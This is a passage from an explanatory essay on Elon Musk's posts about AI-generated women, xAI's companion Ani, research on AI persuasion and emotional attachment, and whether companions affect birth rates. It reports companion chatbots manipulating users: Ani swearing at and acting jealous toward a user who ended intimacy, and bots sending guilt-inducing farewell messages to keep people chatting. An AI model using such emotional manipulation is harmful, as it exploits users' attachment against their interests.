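Landymore describes Claudia as Musk's "latest fixation" but cites no earlier post about her, and Musk's two-word post is weak evidence of a fixation. InternetUA says that he actively supports her, but it also gives no examples from before the quarrel.

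When Musk wrote in his caption of 18 November that "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system", he may simply have meant AI, rather than machines far cleverer than any that exist. He had said in October that he would use "SI" in place of "AI", and he spelled the term as two words, as Trump's order does. If he did mean AI, he was perhaps also suggesting that this video was already hacking viewers' limbic systems.

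Musk probably didn't mean the caption as a warning, since he would hardly have sent Grimes one of Claudia's songs that same morning if he were seriously alarmed by what they do to people. There is still a fair case for reading it as one. Open Magazine notes that Musk endorsed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI systems that escape human control, and that he has voiced such fears. To "hack" something usually means to break into it without permission. If CLODYSSEY was the video he was captioning, its Siren who sings people to their deaths would also fit a warning.

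Taken as praise, the caption means that the song bypasses listeners' judgement and works directly on their feelings. People often compliment pop music this way, and Guadamuz describes a similar reaction in himself, replaying videos of a kind he had always disliked. Musk also had a business reason to be pleased, since he was about to put "SI" into his company's name.

But the caption is also a joke in the style of slopcore. The p(doom) song sets a rising fear of catastrophe to a catchy tune, and the caption similarly presents something sinister as a treat. Musk had already joked about CLODYSSEY in October, and later on 18 November he awarded the Mandate of Heaven to a rocket. Most likely, he enjoyed the song, found it funny that an AI could make him enjoy it, and meant the caption as joking praise. He may also believe the prediction, since people who joke about their p(doom) usually have a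 real estimate in mind.

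## Musk's earlier promotion of AI-generated women

Musk had been promoting AI-generated women, most of them from his own company, for sixteen months when Grimes complained. Without this history, his three reported posts about Claudia would hardly justify the word "fixation". Landymore had it in mind when he wrote of Musk's "open lust for AI-generated women". The best known of these women is Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app with blonde pigtails and a short black dress, who talks aloud, flirts, and will hold sexual conversations.

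### How Ani works

xAI introduced Ani on 14 July 2025. The Express Tribune's *Grimes’ new music video sparks claims Elon Musk based AI chatbot Ani* puts this in June, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend* quotes Musk announcing the feature on 14 July and calling it a "soft launch", so June is probably a slip.

Reports also differ on whether the companions required a paid subscription. Musk addressed his announcement to subscribers of SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month, but according to The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’*, any Grok user could turn them on. Both may be right, because free users seem to have had a limited version. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reproduces a launch-day post by a Japanese user who had reached level four without unlocking a new outfit and wondered whether the free version left it out.

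The levels come from an affection score, shown as a meter beside Ani. According to KOCPC, the score rises when the user chats with her, compliments her and spends time with her, though the Japanese user complained that only flirting raised it, not ordinary conversation. At higher levels she becomes more affectionate, wears less and behaves more sexually. Conger adds in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a New York Times report from the autumn of 2025, that users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams.

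By January 2026 the companions also had "streaks", which reward unbroken use with new clothing, and phone notifications inviting the user to resume a conversation, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The American non-profit, which reviews media for parents, compares these features to mobile games and online gambling. Users have to keep talking to get more intimacy and have to pay for full access to the companions, so xAI profits from their attachment.

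xAI did not invent this design. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested the five most popular apps built specifically for companionship, which don't include Grok. They found that levels and erotica were common, and that all five apps used "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that benefit the company at the user's expense. But one of the five, Nomi, has no levels, so a companion can do without them.

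xAI was more unusual in designing the woman itself. Conger reports that Meta and OpenAI had kept away from sexual chatbots, and that smaller companies usually let users create their own characters. xAI also wrote a personality for Ani, whom MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes as possessive. A married user called Carlos found this out when he told Ani that he no longer wanted their conversations to be intimate. He told Conger that the chatbot swore at him and acted jealous.

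Musk personally oversaw Ani's development, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by The Daily Beast. The investigation also found that xAI had collected data on employees' faces and voices to make its avatars more lifelike. At a staff meeting in April 2025, a company lawyer explained why xAI needed the data, and some employees felt compelled to provide it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. xAI denies forcing anyone, according to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*.

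### Age checks and objections

At launch, Apple's App Store offered Grok to anyone aged 12 or over, although Apple's rules forbid "overtly sexual" material, as 9to5Mac pointed out. Ani's only age check was asking for the user's year of birth. Henrys tested it for the British broadcaster LBC in *'I'm feeling spicy'*, soon after new UK rules on age checks for adult content took effect. Choosing a year after 2012 blocked the user, but switching devices removed the block. When the tester claimed to be 12, the chatbot declined to have sex but continued the flirtatious relationship. A child-safety option in the account settings disabled Ani, but it had to be switched on first.

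By the time of Conger's report, users had to give a birth year that made them over 18, though they could enter a false one. Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that the website didn't ask for an age. It rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

Most official objections were about children. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and ten other companies, urging them to do more to keep AI-generated erotic content away from minors. The British government told LBC that adults may choose to have an "online girlfriend", but that no child should have access to an erotic chatbot. The OECD's *Grok AI Companions Generate Harmful and Sexualized Content, Raising Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also mentions violent and antisemitic output from the companions. Such entries aren't the organisation's official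 view.

Only one of these critics came close to Grimes's complaint, which was about what grown men do with AI. *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* (2025), from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), warned that sexual chatbots harm adults too, because users become attached to something that "can’t offer genuine connection or boundaries". NCOSE campaigns against pornography in general, so it would probably oppose Ani however well xAI checked ages. Grimes was also concerned about the AI's dignity, which none of these groups mentioned.

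xAI did not answer when Conger and LBC asked about its safeguards. Five days after the launch, Musk announced a separate app for children, Baby Grok, according to The Christian Post. Grok itself already had a companion for younger users, a red panda called Good Rudi, but this did not solve the problem. Common Sense Media found that long conversations with the panda could turn sexual, and NCOSE (2026) was still asking xAI to withdraw it from children in April.

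Musk has also defended the companions by saying that they will help people strengthen their real-world relationships. In August 2025 he predicted that they would "counter-intuitively" raise the birth rate. Alex Cardinell, who founded the company that makes Nomi and has a commercial interest in companions, gave Conger a more modest defence that doesn't depend on Musk's prediction. He said that many of his users are divorced or widowed, that they talk to a companion about much more than sex, and that exploring desire is safer with a chatbot than on a date.

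Sources from 2026 conflict on whether Ani is still available. According to a note in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, a January 2026 paper, Grok's companion mode "was later removed". But Common Sense Media was testing the companions that month, and a review by the child-safety group Protect Young Eyes that was online in July still listed Ani. The note may refer to a temporary change, and Ani was most likely still available when Musk and Grimes argued in November.

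### The posts that drew comment

Musk has also posted women generated with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. Three of the posts below are about this tool. The first was reported in the Express Tribune's *Elon Musk’s new AI prompt gains attention online*, the second by the AI tools site AIChief, and the third in PinkNews' *Elon Musk announces new Grok horrors after child sexual images scandal* (2026). The earlier posts, including the one described in Olson's *Elon Musk Is Cashing In On The AI Romance Boom* (2025), are about Ani.

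| Date | What Musk posted | xAI product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | News of the companions, which he called "pretty cool" | Ani | Gizmodo |
| 16 July 2025 | Praise for Ani in the early hours, with Grok's app-store rankings | Ani | Olson |
| August 2025 | His prediction about the birth rate | Companions | Conger |
| 14 October 2025 | A tip to type "add a girlfriend" to any video | Grok Imagine | The Express Tribune |
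| 8 November 2025 | A woman in the rain saying "I will always love you", then a clip of the actress Sydney Sweeney's likeness | Grok Imagine | AIChief |
| January 2026 | A longer video, again with Sweeney's likeness | Grok Imagine | PinkNews |

Conger also mentions a clip of Ani dancing in underwear, which Musk shared at some point before her report.

The woman in the rain attracted the most ridicule. Musk wrote the prompt himself: "She smiles and says, 'I will always love you.'" He posted the result at 4:20 on a Saturday morning, New York time, just after Tesla's shareholders had approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion. Users of X mocked him, and the novelist Joyce Carol Oates called him disconnected from everyday joys, according to BitDegree's *Elon Musk Sparks Debate with AI Video Made by Grok Imagine*. (BitDegree dates the video to 9 November, but that Saturday was the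 8th, and at 4:20 in the morning in New York the 9th had not yet begun anywhere in the world.)

According to Mahavadi's *Grok Imagine Sparks Debate Over AI’s Emotional Depth*, Musk shared the second clip only 24 minutes after this post. In it, the imitation Sweeney says, "You are so cringe." Musk seems to have made the joke about himself before most of his critics did, though the first post on its own can easily make him look lonely.

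The other Grok Imagine posts look even less like longing. Musk demonstrated "add a girlfriend" on an animated banana, and other users then generated partners for their pets. The January video, by the graphic designer Alex Patrascu, is an advertisement in which two generated characters discuss how Grok's videos now last ten seconds and have better sound.

Sweeney, unlike Ani or Claudia, is a real person, and a much more serious dispute about Grok concerned images of real people made without their consent. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Requests to Grok's public account on X then surged, many of them to undress women and children in photographs. The New York Times (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, about fourteen times as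 many as in the previous nine. xAI first limited image generation to paying users, which victims called "insulting", according to Nolan (2026), and then restricted the editing of photographs of real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) shows that the problem persisted into June. Those images had real victims, which a video of Claudia does not, and Grimes's phrase "fake women" doesn't cover them.

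### The theory that Ani was modelled on Grimes

Some fans believe that Musk based Ani on Grimes, citing a physical resemblance and the couple's past relationship. The theory spread again on 20 October 2025, when Grimes released the video for her song "Artificial Angels". According to The Express Tribune, Ani appears in it repeatedly, and Grimes dances beside her before seeming to turn into her. One viewer took this as a quiet confirmation, but Grimes had not confirmed the theory when the paper reported it.

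Borlando, in *Anime army girls, cave people, fake weapons, and more*, describes the same video as a broad satire of AI and war, and doesn't mention Ani. In her account, anime avatars carry weapons and dance at a North Korean parade, cavemen fall in love with avatars and drones, and Grimes smokes a cigarette from a packet marked "OpenAI". Grimes also hunts an "artificial" version of herself with a bow and arrow. This double is bubbly and wears pastels, whereas Ani is a goth who wears black. The video is about an artificial Grimes, but it satirizes the whole industry and doesn't show whom xAI's designers had in mind when they created Ani.

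A simpler possible explanation for the likeness is that Ani's designers and Grimes both borrowed from the same kind of anime, without either copying the other. As soon as Ani appeared, people compared her with Misa Amane, a character from the Japanese manga *Death Note*, which Grimes admires and referred to in her 2022 song "Shinigami Eyes". Musk's reported role in the design makes the fans' theory possible, but nobody has produced a sketch, an instruction or a witness to support it.

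### Fixation or advertising

Every post in the table promotes an xAI product, and the company had good reason to promote it. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, the month of Ani's launch, up from 16 in 2022. xAI was behind its rivals, and the largest of them had avoided this fast-growing market. Olson describes Musk posting about Ani in the small hours, but he was also pointing to Grok's rise in the app-store rankings, which makes the posts seem less obsessive. The strategy seems to have worked. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, which presumably includes images as well as companions.

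Musk also promoted a male character. Three days after Ani's launch, he said that a male companion, Valentine, was on the way (Euronews, 2025), though the company was also advertising for an engineer to work on "waifus". The posts that reached the press are also a biased sample, since journalists pick out the ones people laugh at. Showing a fixation would require knowing what proportion of all the Grok videos Musk shared were of women.

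Advertising only partly explains Musk's choices, which also suggest a personal taste that he has repeatedly shown in public. He could have demonstrated a video generator with anything, but he chose a woman promising to love him for ever. Many chief executives would also have left Ani's design to somebody else.

Claudia is the hardest to explain as advertising, because she isn't Musk's product. He did have an indirect interest in her. In October 2026 he said that his company's Grok Bot would use Claude, Midjourney and Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*), and anabology has used all three to make Claudia's films, so a good Claudia video shows roughly what Grok Bot might produce. But Musk mentioned no product in either of his posts about her on 18 November, and the simplest explanation is that he liked the songs. Those posts, rather than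 the flirtatious companion his company built, are therefore the best evidence that his interest in generated women goes beyond business. They are evidence of enthusiasm, though, and "fixation" remains Grimes's guess about his state of mind.

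## Whether AI can "hack your limbic system"

Musk had been making this prediction for over a year before he put it in a caption. Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future* dates an earlier version to 21 August 2025, five weeks after xAI introduced Ani. Musk wrote that AI "is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system" in the same post as his prediction about the birth rate. In video games, to "one-shot" an opponent means to kill it with a single hit. People online also use the word when one encounter with a drug, a guru or a chatbot permanently changes someone.

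Futurism joked at the time that the limbic system most at risk was probably Musk's own, given how much he was posting about Ani. Musk later partly agreed, writing on 19 October 2026 that "super persuasive super intelligences" could do this to many people and that "I might be one of them", according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). The Claudia caption followed a month later.

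The three posts conflate two ideas, that AI will influence people's feelings and that it will talk them into things. Researchers test these separately and get quite different results.

### What the limbic system is

The structures of the limbic system lie deep in the brain. Lists vary, but most include the amygdala, which helps detect threats, the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. The French surgeon Paul Broca named the region in 1878 after the Latin word for a border, because part of it forms a rim around the brain stem. In 1952 the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that these structures work together as a system that produces emotion.

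Many neuroscientists now find the term "limbic system" too loose. MacLean gave the hippocampus a central role in emotion, but people who lose it mainly lose the ability to form new memories. Emotion also depends on parts of the cortex that aren't usually counted as limbic, and nobody has found a rule for deciding which structures belong. Joseph LeDoux, known for his work on the amygdala and fear, has argued for dropping the idea. So the brain probably has no single emotional center for an AI to hack.

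Taken literally, the prediction is also too easy to satisfy. In 2001, Anne Blood and Robert Zatorre scanned the brains of people listening to music that gave them chills, and found changes in blood flow in the amygdala and in areas linked to reward. If that counts as hacking, any song that somebody loves does it, and Claudia's songs may well do it too.

The claim is worth testing if it is about people rather than parts of the brain. AI might change what people believe, make them attached to it, or hold their attention when they would be better off doing something else. The word "hack" implies that AI does this by bypassing their judgement.

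### Changing what people believe

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on belief, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change the rating, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the models moved ratings by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move them by 15.9 points.

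Supplying information was the most persuasive approach. Models instructed to give facts and evidence moved people 27% further than models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories, both did worse than that basic instruction. These results are evidence against the view that AI will win people over through their emotions.

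AI is now also more persuasive than people who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used similar ratings but had some participants chat with a human persuader. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000.

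| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost.

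The AI shifted opinions by roughly 13 points on average, but that isn't the share of people who changed sides. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 in 100 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 in 100 after talking to a human. Some of them would have switched anyway, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The gap between AI and human persuaders, about 16 or 17 people in 100, is therefore the safer figure.

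The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it wrote. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The number of claims predicted how far people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. This gives some support to the word "hack", because few people can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and they may simply be impressed by the number.

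But the AI's effect didn't wear off faster than the human persuaders', as it should have if the AI had only overwhelmed people. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation doesn't come close to changing most people for good, so "one-shot" is an exaggeration.

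In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, which is different from changing their minds. They had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and gave a name and email address. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

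In the second of their two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. So for every 100 people who had the conversation, about 20 signed who otherwise wouldn't have. That is one extra signature for every five conversations:

100 / 19.7 = 5.1

The first experiment found a smaller effect of 12.8 percentage points, or one extra signature for every eight conversations. Either way, the effect is large for a seven-minute conversation. But it was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly prompting sympathisers to act.

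Facts mattered much less here. The researchers compared eight strategies, and the one based on information about the issue came last, with about 16 extra signatures per 100 people. The others, which included stirring up emotion, asking people to imagine regretting it later, and getting them to plan when and how they would act, averaged about 20. Letting the model combine them all worked best, at nearly 24. Of the persuasion experiments, this one comes closest to supporting Musk's picture of AI working on feelings, although the differences between strategies were small.

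### Making people attached

The evidence on attachment is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants were assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been struggling already.

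*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found clearer effects by changing how the AI behaved. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more interested in the user, and more likely to claim emotions and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team made five versions of one model this way, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

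People who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and felt 10 points better understood. They also became more eager to seek companionship from AI in future. These differences are modest, and the moderately warm version had the strongest effect, while the warmest put people off somewhat. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once.

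The most worrying result is that 23% of participants, across all the versions, came to want the AI more while liking it less. Addiction researchers separate wanting from liking because people can crave something they no longer much enjoy. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session this lead had shrunk to 4 points, but their sadness at parting had grown.

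Not all of that was due to warmth, because some people given a cold version showed the same pattern. The researchers calculated that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI rather than a cold one, one more will develop the pattern. If the conversations are also about personal matters, it is one more for every 11.

Craving without enjoyment is a reasonable description of what a hacked emotional system would look like, so this is the best experimental evidence for Musk's prediction. It is also limited. The team sorted people by the trend in their own ratings over one month, and such ratings are noisy. Warmth made no measurable difference to participants' mental health or social lives, in either direction. (None of the five versions was anything like Ani, however.)

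Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI more, by nearly 9 points, whereas Fang and colleagues found that the topic of conversation had no significant effect on dependence. Fang and colleagues' trial, run by MIT and OpenAI, may have been too small to detect an effect, because it divided its 981 participants among nine combinations of voice and topic, with about 109 in each.

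*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group without AI, because comparing one chatbot with another can't show the effect of using a chatbot at all. For three weeks, some participants chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, while the rest played word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health, but those who thought of it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more.

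According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. As the title suggests, AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, yet it also shifted the preferences of those who hadn't, which is a smaller example of the gap between wanting something and benefiting from it.

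### Holding attention

To show that AI holds people's attention against their interest, researchers need evidence that people stay longer and that they would have been better off leaving. No single experiment seems to show both.

Companion apps can get people to stay in a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells to such apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret. In tests on about 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. This fits "hack" better than most of the persuasion results do, although staying for a few more messages does little harm.

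Separate evidence suggests that some people would be better off with less AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Among 100 people ranked by loneliness, a change of that size would move the person in the middle by about four places.

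That is a small effect, and their general mood didn't improve. But they saw more people in person, without working any less. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so it apparently reduced their contact with other people even when its responses weren't meant to charm them.

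The dropout rates are a reason for caution. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who left. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported using AI less. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups, so people may have changed their habits less than they thought.

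The evidence is weaker for heavy users of AI companions, the people one would worry about most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. People who used it for companionship had lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so unhappiness may have led people to the companions. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

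### Videos that don't answer back

Nearly all these experiments involve conversation, but Claudia only sings to viewers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters, because they also had people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, so reading the message still had about 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation.

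AI persuasion can therefore work without conversation, but a song is a poor way to deliver it. If the number of claims is what changes minds, a chorus that repeats the same few lines must be among the least efficient formats. WHITEPILL might make someone feel better about AI, but it is less likely to persuade them by argument.

Attachment may carry over better. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described "para-social interaction", the one-sided intimacy that audiences feel with performers on radio and television. Audiences have since come to feel it with performers who don't exist. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese singer with a synthetic voice and an animated body, has had devoted fans since 2007, long before generative AI. In 2018 a man named Akihiko Kondo held a wedding with her. His case is extreme, but it shows that somebody can fall in love with a singer who isn't intelligent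 and doesn't even pretend to be a person.

An AI's ability to talk back does seem to help with loneliness. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an experiment in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People who watch Claudia are roughly like the YouTube viewers. This is about the closest evidence available, since nobody appears to have run an experiment on attachment to AI-generated singers.

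Claudia is openly artificial, but knowing that a persona is artificial seems to offer viewers little protection. Jan-Philipp Stein, Priska Breves and Nora Anders compared viewers' responses to a human and a virtual influencer and found no significant difference in parasocial interaction. The participants in Kirk's trial knew that they were talking to a machine, yet many became attached to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

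A warning may do more than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views, and the warning helped them resist. This is probably because a warning alerts people that the AI may be trying to influence them, as well as identifying it as AI, which is all a label does. Musk's caption serves as both a label and a warning, whatever he meant by it.

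### Whether this is anything new

A sceptic could accept all these results and reply that older media do the same. Audiences fell for film stars and cried over soap operas. Zhao and colleagues point out that giving up social media has also led people to spend more time with others offline. Even the petition results have precedents. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that their effects were comparable to, though often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing.

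An AI also has to get people to listen before it can persuade them. The researchers paid their participants, who spent about 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger, which few people would do unprompted. How many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre advertisement seen by ten million people can achieve more than a brilliant chatbot that nobody uses. Claudia has an advantage in reaching people because they watch her for fun.

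Experiments so far give surprisingly little support to the usual reply to the sceptic, which is that AI can affect people more than a film or a soap opera because it adapts to each person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, including age, politics and initial opinion, and this made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their models a memory of earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how attached they became. They also found warm models without any memory personal, so a friendly manner may create much of the impression of being known.

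Choosing replies that tend to persuade people in general has worked better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of a much larger commercial model. The method relies on a record of what has worked on thousands of other people and requires no information about the individual.

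The same could happen with songs. A film such as FABLE costs a few hundred dollars, so somebody could generate many versions, see which ones people replay, and make more like those. The pop industry has always worked roughly like this, but it could never try so many songs so cheaply. Feeds such as X's also already select different videos for different users. Nobody knows whether this would produce songs that people crave without enjoying, but it is a more plausible route to what Musk predicted than a singer who knows her listeners personally.

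## Whether AI companions affect the birth rate

Grimes and Musk both think AI could affect the birth rate, but they disagree about the direction. Grimes wrote that a man who worries in public about the birth rate should not "publicly advocate for its demise". In August 2025, Musk had predicted that AI would increase the birth rate, in the same post as his first remark about the limbic system. According to Futurism, he added, "Also, we’re gonna program it that way."

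In 2022 Musk called a collapsing birth rate "the biggest danger civilization faces by far", according to Fortune (2024). Some experts disagree, including Emily Klancher Merchant and Win Brown, who compared the campaign for more births to a Ponzi scheme in which new generations carry the weight of older ones. Musk's promotion of artificial women appears to conflict with his concern about births unless AI raises the birth rate, as he expects.

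The two halves of Musk's post can be reconciled, though Futurism thinks they contradict each other. An AI with a strong emotional influence on people could encourage them to have children as easily as discourage them, and Musk's plan to "program it that way" would need that influence to work.

### What each of them would have to show

For Grimes to be right, AI companions must cause some people to stop looking for a human partner or lose the one they have. Some of those people must then go without children they would otherwise have had, rather than have them a few years later. Each of these conditions reduces the number of people affected.

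Musk is right only if AI brings couples together, or persuades couples to have a child, more often than it keeps people apart. He didn't explain how it would. A shy person might gain confidence by practising conversation with a companion, or the companion might urge its user to go on dates. The petition experiments show that AI can get people to act, but signing a petition takes much less commitment than dating or having a child. The AI also mostly moved people who already agreed with it, so an AI that encouraged parenthood would probably work best on people who already wanted children.

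Ani's design works against users finding partners, because xAI profits when they stay attached to the companion and loses customers if they marry and stop using it. Dating apps also lose customers who marry, and they still lead to marriages, but people use those apps to find a partner.

### Births were falling before AI companions

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she went through life having them at the rates recorded for each age in a given year. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The American rate fell to a record low of 1.57 in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation carried by To Vima. The official figures in Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, give the same answer. Their yearly rates for eight age groups add up to 314.8 births per 1,000 women, and a woman spends five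 years in each group:

314.8 × 5 / 1,000 = 1.57

Many countries have lower fertility rates. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) puts Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy below 1.5 children per woman, and South Korea, Singapore and China at or below 1. The world's rate has probably dropped below replacement too, according to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

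AI companions came too late to have started the decline in births. In the United States, yearly births stayed at roughly 65 to 70 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 from 1980 until 2007, then began to fall. By 2025 the rate was 53.1, which was 23% below its 2007 level. Hamilton and colleagues report that the number of births fell by an average of 2% a year from 2015 to 2020 and has generally fluctuated since. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the number of companion apps rose sharply over the next few years. Ani can hardly have affected the 2025 figures, because xAI introduced her in July of that year and a child conceived then was due in April 2026.

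AI companions could still lower the birth rate further by giving adults another way to spend their lives without children. Kearney and Levine attribute low fertility to "shifting priorities", meaning that norms about work, parenting and leisure have changed and adults have more alternatives to raising children.

### How many people have an artificial partner

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary a lot with the question asked and the group surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults ever do so. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 7% for adults under 30 and 6% for those aged 30 to 49. These figures include people who want a chatbot only as a friend.

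Surveys about AI romance find more users than surveys about AI companions, which is odd, since an artificial girlfriend is presumably a kind of companion. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of people aged 18 to 28, in which 10% had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who had a human partner. Of these, 15% often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had tried it.

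The 15% is probably too high. Willoughby and colleagues recruited participants from commercial panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and young people on such panels often claim to do rare things. In a 2022 Pew survey of people recruited in a similar way, 12% of those under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Willoughby's team used attention checks to remove careless answers, but 15% of the final sample still described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above what most surveys of young Americans find. The published report also gives conflicting figures, 68% in its summary and 88% in its main text, for the share of regular users who find it easier to discuss feelings with the AI than with real people.

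*The Age of Companion Bots Has Arrived* (Rainie, 2026) uses an even looser definition, counting people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves as companion users. That includes people who play word games with ChatGPT, most of whom wouldn't consider themselves companion users. For estimating the effect on the birth rate, 10% of young adults seems a reasonable figure for companion use, though it may be too high.

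It is much harder to find out whether users are less likely to date or marry. Willoughby and colleagues left out single people, so their survey can't answer this. Among the people they did ask, 17% of married participants often chatted with a romantic AI, compared with 13% of those who were dating. An earlier Institute for Family Studies survey of adults under 40 found that 7% of those who were neither married nor cohabiting were open to a romance with an AI. That figure measures only willingness, not any later effect on their dating lives.

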